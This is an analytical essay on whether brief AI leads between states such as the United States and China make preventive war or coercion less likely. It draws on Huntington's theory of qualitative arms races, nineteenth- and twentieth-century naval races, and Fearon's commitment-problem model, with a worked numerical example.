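# Do Short-Lived Leads in AI Make Preventive War and Coercion Less Likely?

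## What preventive war, coercion and an AI lead are

Governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military and economic power, and competing states develop it at different rates. Suppose that the best AI systems in state A are six months ahead of the best in state B. Does B have a reason to attack A's data centres, the buildings of specialised chips where A trains and runs those systems? Does A have a reason to attack or threaten B before the six months run out?

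Scholars of war asked similar questions about nuclear weapons and rising powers long before they asked them about AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The answer may depend largely on how long a lead lasts. In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that races in new kinds of weapon are less likely to end in war than races in numbers, because each new weapon restarts the contest. If AI leads vanish within months, his argument might apply to them too, but such short leads might also give the state in front a reason to act quickly.

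In the example, A is the leader and B is the laggard, which means only that A is ahead of its rival B in AI at a given moment. The lag is the time B needs to reach A's current level. A six-month lag does not mean that B will catch up in six months, since A will probably have advanced by then.

### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. It launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Governments sometimes use one term for both. After September 2001, for example, the United States used "preemption" for a policy that included striking threats that were not yet imminent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and four colleagues, keeps the older distinction, describing prevention as fighting sooner rather than later and pre-emption as striking first rather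 than second.

Clear cases of pre-emption are rare. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. According to RAND's study, that war is arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive one in a century. Preventive attacks, such as Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, are more common but still infrequent. Germany in 1914 is a larger and more complicated case. Its leaders overestimated Russia's growth and believed that industrialisation would soon make Russia too powerful to defeat. They also thought a major European war was inevitable, so they preferred to fight at once rather than a few years later.

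The same distinction applies with AI in place of Russian industry. If B's intelligence services learn that A will launch a disabling cyberattack next week, and B strikes to forestall it, B's attack is pre-emptive. If B strikes because it expects A's AI to make A unbeatable in three years, the attack is preventive. A pre-emptive attacker has to assess forces that already exist and judge whether the enemy has really committed itself to using them. A preventive attacker has to forecast forces that do not exist yet, and RAND observes that it tends to infer the rival's hostility from a general picture of the rival rather than a specific plan. With AI, B must predict both how capable A's systems will become and what A's armed forces will manage to do with them. International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one, which makes a preventive attack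 more politically damaging.

Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), distinguished preventive war from war driven by fear of surprise attack by what a state compares. Fear of surprise attack depends on the gap between striking first and striking second, which leaves out how the state expects to fare if peace holds. A state that is satisfied and optimistic may hold back even when striking first would bring an advantage, whereas a state that expects its position to deteriorate badly can rationally strike for a slight one. So B's view of its own prospects matters to preventive war, apart from today's balance of forces.

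Writers on the subject describe the timing in terms of windows. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state is stronger than it expects to be later. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is, or expects to be, weak enough for a rival to exploit. A's six months are a window of opportunity for A, and they may be a window of vulnerability for B. Sometimes a window depends on how long a target can still be destroyed, rather than on the balance of power. Israel saw Osirak as a long-term threat that it could remove only by acting at once. B might reason in the same way if A were about to copy its systems to hardened or hidden sites.

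### What counts as an attack

In the debate about AI, "attack" covers more than war. Mueller defines preventive attack loosely in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. His definition includes armed force and associated means such as cyberattack, but not the tools of normal peaceful competition, so a ban on selling chips to a rival doesn't count. The targets he lists include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, the power supply, the AI models themselves, and people, from researchers to investors.

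Covert cyber sabotage is at the lowest level. B corrupts the computation that is producing A's next model, and A may mistake the damage for a fault of its own. Mueller points out that some of these methods cost so little that an attacker has little incentive to refrain even when the chance of success is tiny. B therefore needs only to believe that a few weeks' delay is worth having and that nobody will trace the damage, even if it doesn't think A's lead threatens its survival.

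If B bombs a data centre or hits it with missiles, A will know who did it or soon find out, so B has to weigh the delay it gains against whatever A does in return. A lead too small to justify bombing could therefore still justify sabotage. A state would presumably start a general war only if it saw its survival or its standing as a great power at stake. The jumps between these levels of force may be large. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If that is right, a state can hope to delay a single project by limited means, but an attempt to destroy a rival's whole AI industry by force would start near the highest level.

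AI sites might also be attacked in a war that AI did not cause. In a war over Taiwan, to use Mueller's example, either the United States or China might strike the other's AI sector to weaken or pressure it. Such a strike would provide little evidence about whether AI leads cause wars.

### Coercion

Coercion is the use of threats or limited harm to make another state do something or refrain from it. It takes two forms, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is meant to preserve the status quo, as when state A warns state B that it will answer any strike on its data centres with strikes on B's. Compellence is meant to change what the target is doing. For example, A might demand that B close an AI project or give way in a territorial dispute, and threaten or inflict harm until B complies. RAND notes that the two forms overlap, because compelling an enemy to halt an action can also be described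 as deterring it from continuing. A demand that B stop a half-finished training run fits either description.

A coercer's demands can be unrelated to AI. A state with an advantage in AI-assisted cyberattack might use it to extract trade terms, much as states have used naval superiority. A laggard can also coerce the leader if it is able to attack the leader's data centres. When a threat succeeds, nobody fights, so a lead could change what states concede to each other without raising the number of wars.

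### Four things people call a lead

This section distinguishes four meanings of "the lead", which people often treat as one quantity. Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as US companies lead their Chinese rivals. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and getting no clear answer. Qian attributes this partly to conversations that shift among model quality, talent, electricity, data and commercial use.

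**A lead in the best model** is a lead in what the most capable trained system can do. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts China's best models about six months behind the best American ones, while *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent. Both could be true, since a small difference in test scores may take months to close. The estimate in months matters more for questions about windows, because a window is a length of time.

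A lead in **computing power** is an advantage in the chips and data centres that developers need to train models and run them for customers. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. A January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs put US firms' share of the world's total at about 70 percent and Chinese firms' at about 10 percent, a ratio of seven to one. The estimates may differ because of their dates or what each source counted. Both show a far larger advantage than a six-month lag in models would suggest, so nobody can infer the size of one lead from the other. Computing power also has a physical location, which makes it the most obvious target for bombing.

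**Use in the armed forces and the economy.** A state can have the best model and make little use of it, and a general deciding whether to fight this year needs AI that the forces can use this year. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), Kahl and Mitre thought the United States was narrowly ahead in frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, but much less secure elsewhere, citing slow procurement at the Pentagon and China's lead in installing industrial robots. Others dispute the economic part. A later *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika summarised in November 2026, argues that the United States holds the decisive advantage in adopting AI, partly because its firms use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese firms do. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) borrows a comparison from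 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in which the first state to build very advanced AI wins a sprint and then faces a marathon of adoption. Jackson adds that accidents and misuse will reduce the benefits along the way, so a state that loses the sprint could still come out ahead.

**The ability to improve AI faster.** This lead is a faster rate of improvement, whereas the other three measure how far ahead the leader is. It could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Some definitions of AGI include self-improvement. Mueller's, in Kreps and colleagues, requires AI that performs a broad range of important tasks better or more efficiently than humans and is capable of autonomous self-improvement.

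The time B needs to reach A's present level, or the lag, doesn't show whether A is advancing faster than B. Suppose B advances one step a month and A is six steps ahead. If A also advances one step a month, the lag stays at six months. If A doubles its pace, today's lag is still six months, but by the time B reaches A's present level, A will be twelve steps ahead and the lag will have grown to twelve months. The first case is compatible with a transient lead, which rivals' progress or the next generation of systems will probably erase. The second is a compounding lead, which helps its holder pull further ahead.

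### Who is competing

In late 2026 the main competitors are American and Chinese companies, backed by their governments. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It counts dozens of Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained a model entirely on Chinese chips. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both countries keep racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres lending computing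 capacity to Chinese firms.

Calling a state the leader is a simplification, because private firms hold the models. Mueller suggests that Chinese officials might doubt that Washington could effectively control and use AGI built by a US company, and a lead that the US government couldn't use would frighten them less. In China's crowded industry, Gul sees no single point of failure. He has commercial stumbles in mind, but an attacker would also find no single firm whose loss would cripple the industry.

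### The laggard's motive and the leader's motive

B's reason to attack is separate from A's. Mueller writes that the incentive for B, the laggard, might look very strong if its leaders expected that falling too far behind would threaten the state's survival or its position as a leading power. A's promises of good behaviour might not help, because nothing would bind A to them once it was much stronger. Theorists call this the commitment problem. But a laggard may not want to attack. China could choose to be a "fast follower", letting Americans reach AGI first because it expected to put AGI to better use. Mueller notes that this strategy would make espionage a priority and an attack on American laboratories counterproductive.

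The leader, A, may want to preserve its advantage by damaging B's projects, or to use the advantage for something else while it lasts. A is waging preventive war if it strikes B's laboratories because it fears what B will do once it catches up. RAND distinguishes this from opportunistic aggression, in which a state attacks because its victim is especially vulnerable, not because it fears what the victim will do later. Seizing an island because A's AI-equipped forces happen to be superior this year would be opportunistic, even though the timing would also depend on A's expiring lead.

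The expectation that a lead will be short weakens B's motive to attack and strengthens A's motive to act while it is ahead. If B expects to have A's present systems within months, and a fair chance in the next round, an attack would gain it little that waiting would not. A, expecting the same, has reason to make a demand or strike now, because it may not be able to next year. If the lead instead compounds, B has reason to act early and A can wait. A laggard may also accept that every lead so far has been transient but fear that the next one will be permanent, which gives it a reason to attack even while it is closing the gap.

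## Huntington's argument that new weapons restart the race

The classic argument for expecting leads to be short dates from the early nuclear age. In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) asked when each of two old maxims is true: that a state which wants peace should prepare for war, and that arms races always end in war. He defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He therefore did not count the United States' naval expansion in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently was not a reaction to any other state.

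A race begins when one state, the challenger, stops accepting the existing balance and starts building up its arms. It ends in war, in an agreement, or in one side giving up. The outcome depends first on each side's power and the strength of its grievances. Huntington made his claims about weapons only for rivals with roughly equal grievances. Between such rivals, he expected war to become less likely as the race went on, and to be less likely in a race for new weapons than in a race for greater numbers.

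### Marathons and dashes

In a quantitative arms race, each side adds more of the forces it already has. France and Germany competed this way, mainly in numbers of soldiers, for much of the period from 1871 to 1914. Germany added 25,000 men to its army in 1880, citing military reforms abroad, and another 20,000 in 1890 after France had made far more of its young men liable for service. Huntington compared this kind of race to a marathon of unknown length that ends when one or both runners collapse, or when the runner about to lose shoots the other. The state with more resources and determination pulls ahead, and a rival that has fallen well behind will probably never catch up.

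In a qualitative arms race, each side replaces its forces with new and better kinds. A new weapon makes the old stocks less useful, so the two sides start again nearly even. Huntington compared this to a series of hundred-yard dashes, in which the loser of one can hope to win the next. The faster new weapons arrive, the less time either side has to build a commanding lead. He therefore expected rapid innovation to push rivals towards equality, whatever ratio of forces each wanted. He was more cautious about peace, writing only that a qualitative race makes war less likely to the extent that equality does. Equality may not prevent war, since two evenly matched states may each think they can win.

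Huntington thought that one side almost never makes a breakthrough that leaves the other helpless, although states constantly fear it. Before the First World War, private firms developed most weapons and sold them to any government that wanted them, so the major powers had similar weapons. Governments later took over the research and kept it secret, but separate laboratories working on the same problem still tended to reach the same answer at about the same time. By his count, the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. He treated the four-year American monopoly of the atomic bomb as a rare exception that resulted from the Second World War.

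A state that invents a weapon first still needs several years to build it in quantity, and in that time its rival learns of the weapon and starts its own programme. The inventor may therefore never have a large enough lead in numbers to decide a war. Huntington's example of a brief supremacy is the Merrimac, a Confederate ironclad of the American Civil War, which dominated for one day before a Union ironclad met it.

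Finally, Huntington argued that a qualitative race burdens the public less than a quantitative one. A quantitative race takes a growing share of money and men from civilian life. Governments stir up hostility to the enemy to justify the sacrifice, and eventually the public may find the race harder to bear than the risk of war. A qualitative race mostly moves money from old weapons to new ones, and it involves scientists and specialist firms more than the mass of the population. Huntington noted that British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It fell again, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, in the five years around the introduction of the Dreadnought battleship. He thought costs rise sharply only when a state tries to keep its old forces alongside the new.

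Later figures make this part of the argument look weaker. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi 1999) reports that US military spending on research and development doubled between 1981 and 1987, from about $21 billion to $42 billion, while the whole defence budget grew by 38 percent in real terms. The United States was also buying more of its existing weapons, so innovation does not explain all of the budget's growth. But research and development took less than 1 percent of the major powers' military spending before the Second World War and has taken 11 to 13 percent since. An earlier article, *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi 1998), concluded that states put more into developing a weapon when they are level, and that leader and laggard both tend to try harder as the laggard catches up. If so, the equality that Huntington hoped for would make the race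 more expensive.

Huntington's unusual conclusion was that arms control agreements should limit the number of weapons and leave innovation alone. He reasoned that states facing a limit on numbers will compete through new technology, but if new technology is banned, they will go back to building more of the weapons they already have. A ban on intercontinental missiles, for instance, might have set off a race in aircraft and bases.

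### Ironclads and Dreadnoughts

Huntington's fullest example is the mid-nineteenth-century naval race between France and Britain. For almost a hundred years France had kept a navy about two-thirds as strong as Britain's. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line, the large warships that fought in the main battle line, and France had 45. France had little prospect of winning by building more of them, so it concentrated on steam. In 1850 it launched the Napoléon, a screw-driven ship with 92 guns, and Britain had nothing as good until it launched the Agamemnon two years later. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. Britain then used its larger industry to build faster than France, and in 1861 it had 53 afloat to France's 35.

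France had already begun the next round of building, this time with ironclads. It laid down four in 1858 and launched the first in November 1859, thirteen months before Britain launched one. The British Admiralty kept building wooden ships through 1860, and in 1861 it asked for the largest timber purchase in its history. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or building and Britain had seven. By 1866 Britain had 19 and France 13, and the British ships carried heavier guns. The two navies were back to roughly their 1841 ratio of three to two.

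The large French lead in that May 1861 count consisted mostly of unfinished ships. In February 1863 each navy had four ironclads ready for action, with 146 guns on the French ships and 116 on the British. France had been first with the invention and had planned more ships, but it had only a modest advantage in ships that could fight, which fits the claim that slow production reduces a lead. The two countries also did not go to war during several years of French parity or superiority, although their alliance in the Crimean War shows that they had common interests too.

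In the Dreadnought case, the stronger navy moved first. Britain's policy had been never to introduce a ship that made its existing fleet obsolete, but to be ready to outbuild any rival that did. In 1904 Admiral Sir John Fisher proposed breaking this rule by building a battleship whose main armament was all big guns. Many people in Britain thought this would destroy the value of much of their own navy. One British expert calculated that the change forced Britain to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28. Huntington still thought Fisher was right, because the United States authorised two similar ships in March 1905 and Germany was moving the same way. If Britain had waited, it would have given a rival the head start that France had with ironclads.

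Germany welcomed the chance to start again. It had 26 of the older battleships to Britain's 63, but by 1908 it had authorised nine Dreadnoughts to Britain's twelve. Still, it never came close to equality. Its strength in Dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers peaked in 1911 at 64 percent of Britain's. The race slowed after 1912, when even Admiral Tirpitz, who had built up the German fleet, accepted a ratio of 16 British capital ships to 10 German ones.

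These numbers better support the claim that a new weapon restarts the race than the claim that it produces equality. A new weapon wipes out a state's advantage in accumulated stocks, but the state keeps its shipyards, money and skilled workers. Germany went from about 41 percent of the British number in old battleships to a peak of 64 percent in new ones, and France briefly drew level before Britain's industry put it ahead again. The balance seems to have moved towards the ratio of the two states' current building rates, which would be equality only if those rates were the same. Huntington's answer is that innovation has to be faster. Germany did not bring out a still better ship in 1909, but he argued that if it had, Britain would have had to start over and could never have established its clear superiority in Dreadnoughts.

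### Whether each restart brings a new danger of war

Huntington's claim about the length of races is in tension with his claim about new weapons. He held that war is most likely in a race's opening phase, and he identified two dangerous points in it. The first comes when the challenged state responds to the challenger's initial build-up. If it has no allies to turn to and doubts that it can keep up, it may attack while it can still win. Tirpitz expected the German fleet to pass through a "danger zone" in which Britain might destroy it, and Germans repeatedly feared a British attack after 1898, though the British government never seriously considered one. The second comes when the challenged state does nothing at first and then arms in a panic. The challenger may then fight before it loses its gains. In general, Huntington thought, war becomes more likely just before superiority passes from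 one side to the other.

Yet Huntington also wrote that rapid innovation makes arms races "always beginning, never ending". If an arms race is dangerous when it begins and when the lead changes hands, a race that keeps restarting should be more dangerous than a single long one.

Faster innovation reduces the danger of war only if each restart is much safer than the opening of a quantitative race. Suppose, for illustration, that a quantitative race carries a 20 percent chance of war in its opening phase and none afterwards. A qualitative race that restarts every five years has five openings in 25 years, so it is safer overall only if the risk at each opening is below about 4.4 percent. If it restarts every year, the risk at each opening must be below about 0.9 percent.

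Huntington's text contains a good reply, although he did not present it as one. The opening of a race is dangerous because a state has announced that it no longer accepts its place. When a new weapon appears in the middle of a race, each side still wants roughly the same ratio of forces as before. When France launched an ironclad, Britain already knew that France wanted parity at sea. After a restart, no state has much of the new weapon at first, and the state that loses the round expects another one. Huntington's examples of preventive war, or of serious talk about it, fit this reply fairly well because most of them concern a rival's growing numbers of weapons. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because an American building programme was about to end Japanese naval superiority in the western Pacific. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because Egypt was rearming with Soviet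 equipment. The main exception is the small group of Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, which the United States did not do.

The reply has two weaknesses. The first is that new weapons do not arrive regularly. Huntington thought long races grow safer because each side comes to expect and accept regular increases. But he attributed qualitative superiority to discovery, luck and circumstance, so a government in a race for new weapons can't get used to a steady pace in the same way.

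The reply also depends on both sides expecting another round. States sometimes pursue an "ultimate" weapon or an impenetrable defence because it would make further rounds unnecessary. The editors of a 1987 reprint of the essay, published by the Federation of American Scientists, applied this to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. They asked whether a defence that seemed about to work might have put the United States in Tirpitz's danger zone, with the Soviet Union tempted to attack before it was finished. States can also be wrong to think a round is final. Germany's leaders thought their army law of 1893 had given them a force no one could surpass, turned to the navy, and discovered in 1911 that they had fallen behind on land.

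Jeremy Stone, the Federation's director, raised a different worry in a commentary printed with the essay. He argued that the race had stayed peaceful while the West was ahead because the Soviet Union was prepared to wait and catch up. If the Soviet Union won a round, he suggested, a determined leadership there might take risks to exploit its lead before the West caught up. On this view, the safety of a series of short leads depends on the most aggressive state to hold one.

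### What past races show

Huntington listed thirteen arms races from 1840 onwards. The reprint's editors sorted them by type, relying on Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. In the table below, "mixed" means the editors found both quantitative and qualitative competition.

| Race | Years | Type | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Britain, naval | 1840–1866 | Mixed | Petered out |
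| France and Germany, land | 1874–1894 | Quantitative | Petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia, naval | 1884–1904 | Quantitative | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile, naval | 1890–1902 | Mixed | Arms control |
| Britain and Germany, naval | 1898–1912 | Mixed | Petered out |
| France and Germany, land | 1911–1914 | Quantitative | First World War |
| Britain and the United States, naval | 1916–1930 | Mixed | Arms control |
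| Japan and the United States, naval | 1916–1922 | Mixed | Arms control |
| France and Germany, land | 1934–1939 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and Germany, land | 1934–1941 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Germany and Britain, air | 1934–1939 | Mixed | Second World War |
| Japan and the United States, naval | 1934–1941 | Quantitative | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and the United States, nuclear | 1946– | Mainly qualitative | Unfinished in 1987 |

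Four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, compared with one of the six mixed ones. We would expect this pattern if Huntington were right, but it is weak evidence. If the type of race made no difference and the five wars were spread at random among the twelve finished races, at least four would follow quantitative races about one time in eight. Even that calculation treats the wars as independent, although four of the five are the Second World War. That war followed races of both types, and if it is counted once, the only other case is the First World War. The list also contains no finished race that was mainly qualitative. The one candidate, between the United States and the Soviet Union, later ended without a war between them, but fear of nuclear retaliation could explain that just as well.

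The lengths of the races are hard to interpret too. Those that ended in war lasted about five years on average, those that ended in arms control about ten, and those that petered out about twenty. Long races may be safer, but war also cuts a race short, so races that end in war would tend to be the short ones even if the danger never declined.

The likelihood of war might also determine the type of race, rather than the other way around. The editors of the 1987 reprint suggest that governments that expect to fight soon want more of the weapons they already have, while governments that expect years of peace can wait for research. Huntington came close to this view when he wrote that a state that stopped innovating and multiplied its existing weapons would be showing that it meant to go to war. If the expectation of war produces quantitative races, a switch to qualitative racing would be a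 result of safety and might do little to create it.

*The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings, 1974) is a more careful attempt at measurement, using the single case of the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1973. Jennings, a US Army colonel at the National War College, counted a race as quantitative if armaments grew by at least 5 percent a year for three years or more and the rival responded with a similar increase. He counted it as qualitative if weapons that made their predecessors obsolete arrived every five years on average. By these tests, the two countries ran an intense quantitative race from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968. Bombers and missiles for nuclear attack went through six revolutionary changes in 28 years, about one every four years and eight months, which just meets his threshold for a qualitative race.

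As the race became more qualitative, tension seemed to fall. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973. Jennings concluded that the case gave Huntington qualified support, since tension may also have fallen because the Soviet Union needed forces on its border with China and because each superpower had become able to destroy the other. The case also cannot separate the effect of new weapons from the effect of more weapons, because hydrogen bombs and intercontinental bombers arrived in the same few years as the intense race in numbers, when the Korean War had raised American fear of war to its highest level.

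Jennings also found that qualitative and quantitative races overlap. Every major invention set off a smaller quantitative race in the new weapon. For example, the United States developed missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, which was both a technical advance and a way to multiply warheads. He thought a qualitative race would be less stressful for the public than for defence officials, who would always have to worry about the next surprise. Jennings notes that the French political thinker Raymond Aron went further and saw qualitative competition as the main threat to coexistence between the superpowers.

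Some critics doubt that arms races exist as a distinct kind of event. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, called the term mainly a metaphor. States that might fight each other sensibly arm, and most wars break out between states that already saw each other as enemies. Some wars will therefore follow build-ups even if the build-ups cause nothing. He also found that the superpowers rarely responded in detail to each other's programmes. The planned number of American MX missiles, 200, was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator, and Soviet planners worked to five-year economic cycles. If he is right, the superpowers were hardly racing each other in the way Huntington described, though new weapons would still have made their old stocks obsolete.

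Later researchers used statistics to try to settle whether arms races are linked to war, usually by asking whether disputes escalate to war more often when the states involved are racing. In the late 1990s Susan Sample published an article meant to resolve the question. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. They called for studies that followed states over longer periods, included minor powers, considered several causes at once and relied less on military spending. The request about spending matters most for Huntington's thesis, because a spending total does not show whether a state bought more of the same weapons or replaced them with new ones. If he was right that qualitative races seldom raise budgets, a study that identifies races by rising budgets would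 miss many of them.

Mathematical models have produced conflicting results. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a model linking the number of weapons on each side to the chance that either side starts a war, in which some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. This contradicts Huntington in one respect, because it implies that adding weapons can be stabilising if it leaves both sides able to retaliate. But *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a 1986 critique, found that the results depend heavily on assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what nuclear war would be like. In most of the alternative models it develops, arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace.

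Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, instead divides races by whether building up is the best way for a state to protect itself, given the situation it faces. If it is, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. A race is dangerous when a state arms even though it would have been safer not to. A state could make that mistake with old weapons or new ones, so by this standard a race isn't safer just because it is qualitative.

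In his own summary, Huntington concluded that a quantitative race is more likely than a qualitative one to reach a definite end, whether in war, an arms agreement or victory for one side. This is a more modest claim than the one people usually attribute to him. It would be true if qualitative races simply went on, with fewer wars each decade and also fewer settlements.

### What has to be true for the argument to apply

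The historical record cannot confirm Huntington's thesis, so its usefulness for analyzing a new technology depends on whether its mechanism would work for that technology. The mechanism rests on three premises about timing, which may or may not hold for AI.

New weapons can keep restarting the race only if they often make old ones obsolete. They must arrive before the stronger state has turned its larger capacity into a safe superiority, as a better battleship would have had to do around 1909. They must also replace the earlier weapons rather than just add to them, because if the old stocks remain useful, the state that holds more of them keeps part of its advantage when the race restarts.

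The argument also depends on rivals inventing each new weapon at nearly the same time, as when France and Britain launched their first ironclads thirteen months apart. A state that is years late every time gains little from a fresh start. Treating each round as a separate race also assumes that a lead in one round doesn't help a state win the next. If it does, the same state may keep winning however quickly the weapons change.

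Finally, turning an invention into a force that can win a war has to take a long time. Suppose A and B can each build four ships of a new type a year, either would need twenty to win, and A starts a year before B. When A has twenty ships, B already has sixteen, so A would take a large risk by attacking. If each could instead build twenty ships a year, A would have its full fleet before B had a single ship, even though B was still only a year behind. Gray estimated that a new strategic weapon usually takes five to ten years to go from drawing board to deployment, and Huntington also assumed that production takes years. A weapon that its inventor could copy and use within days would give the inventor a large advantage even over a rival only weeks behind.

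## When an expected loss of power makes war rational

Huntington gave reasons why a state that falls behind in a race for new weapons might wait for the next round. Whether waiting is its best choice depends on what its rival would let it have in the meantime, so judging that choice requires a theory of why states fight instead of settling. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts with a puzzle. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence it would produce. The puzzle remains even if a state expects to gain more than it loses by fighting, because its enemy expects costs too, and the two could share the savings from a settlement.

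Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each the equivalent of 0.2. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 0.3 to war. If one state grows stronger, the range of acceptable bargains moves in its favour but does not disappear. According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), the field's widely used textbooks have replaced an older view, in which states simply seek victory, with this view of war as a failure of bargaining.

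Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might miss such a bargain. The first is hidden information. Governments know their own strength and resolve better than their rivals do, and they have reason to conceal or exaggerate both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, for example, Japan could not persuade Russia that its army was good. Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. The second is the commitment problem, which arises because no authority above states can hold a state to a bargain it will later have reason to break.

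*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that researchers had relied too heavily on hidden information to explain war. In the standard models of that kind, a state that knows exactly what its rival would settle for always concedes it, however much that is. But in 1939, the British government became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it would not let him have it.

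### Why a stronger rival cannot promise restraint

The commitment problem becomes severe when the balance of power is about to change. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders who feared a preventive attack might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever its original intentions. Because the promise was plainly unenforceable, there was no point in making it.

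In this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. It may attack even when both governments understand each other perfectly and agree on how fast the balance of power is shifting.

### The condition for attack

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in every later year. The state that expects to decline would win a war with probability p now and p − Δ after the shift, so Δ is its loss of power. War damage reduces its payoff by c per year, with the total spread evenly over all future years. The state values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit today. Receiving 1 every year forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9.

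Fighting now is worth

(p − c) / (1 − δ).

If the state waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year its rival is stronger and will leave it only as much as it could get by fighting then, which is p − Δ − c a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(p − Δ − c) / (1 − δ).

The state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

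δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c).

The left side is the strength the state will lose, discounted by a year because the loss starts next year. On the right, 1 − p + c is the difference between the whole prize this year and what war is worth. The rival can make that concession only once, while the loss of strength continues forever, so the concession is multiplied by the small number 1 − δ. Fearon's condition is the same, except that he writes the cost of war as a single sum.

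The formula applies only while c is no larger than p − Δ, because a state's later share cannot fall below zero. If c is larger than p, war has a negative expected payoff, and the state would rather concede the entire prize than fight. It then attacks only if it expects its rival to attack no matter what it concedes.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. State A is ahead of state B in AI, but its armed forces are not yet using its new systems, so each side would have a 0.5 probability of winning a war today. In a year, A's probability will rise to 0.8 and B's will fall to 0.2. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2 a year, and δ is 0.9.

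Suppose first that A's military lead will be permanent. For B, the laggard, δΔ is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. This exceeds the other side of the inequality, 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.07, so B attacks. War is worth 3 to B, the discounted value of 0.3 a year forever. Waiting is worth at most 1, because A could leave B with nothing after this year's payment.

Suppose that the lead lasts one year, after which the balance returns to even, and that A does not attack during it. When δ is 0.9, a one-year loss is worth a tenth of a permanent one, so the left side falls from 0.27 to 0.027. This is below 0.07, so B waits, provided that A gives it at least 57 percent of the prize in the year before the lead to make up for getting nothing during it.

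This result depends largely on the assumption that A stays peaceful. At its peak, A has a 0.8 chance of winning and is about to fall back to 0.5, which makes it the declining state. It attacks because the same 0.27 exceeds 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.04. A laggard that foresees this expects to have to fight next year with a 0.2 chance of winning, which is as bad for it as a permanent loss of strength, so it attacks now while its chance is 0.5.

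| Situation | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting could bring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard facing a permanent lead | 3.0 | 1.0 | Attack |
| Laggard facing a one-year lead, with a peaceful leader | 3.0 | 3.43 | Wait |
| Leader at its peak, about to lose its lead | 6.0 | 3.7 | Attack |
| Laggard that expects the leader to attack at its peak | 3.0 | 1.0 | Attack first |

Each value in the table is a number of years of the whole prize.

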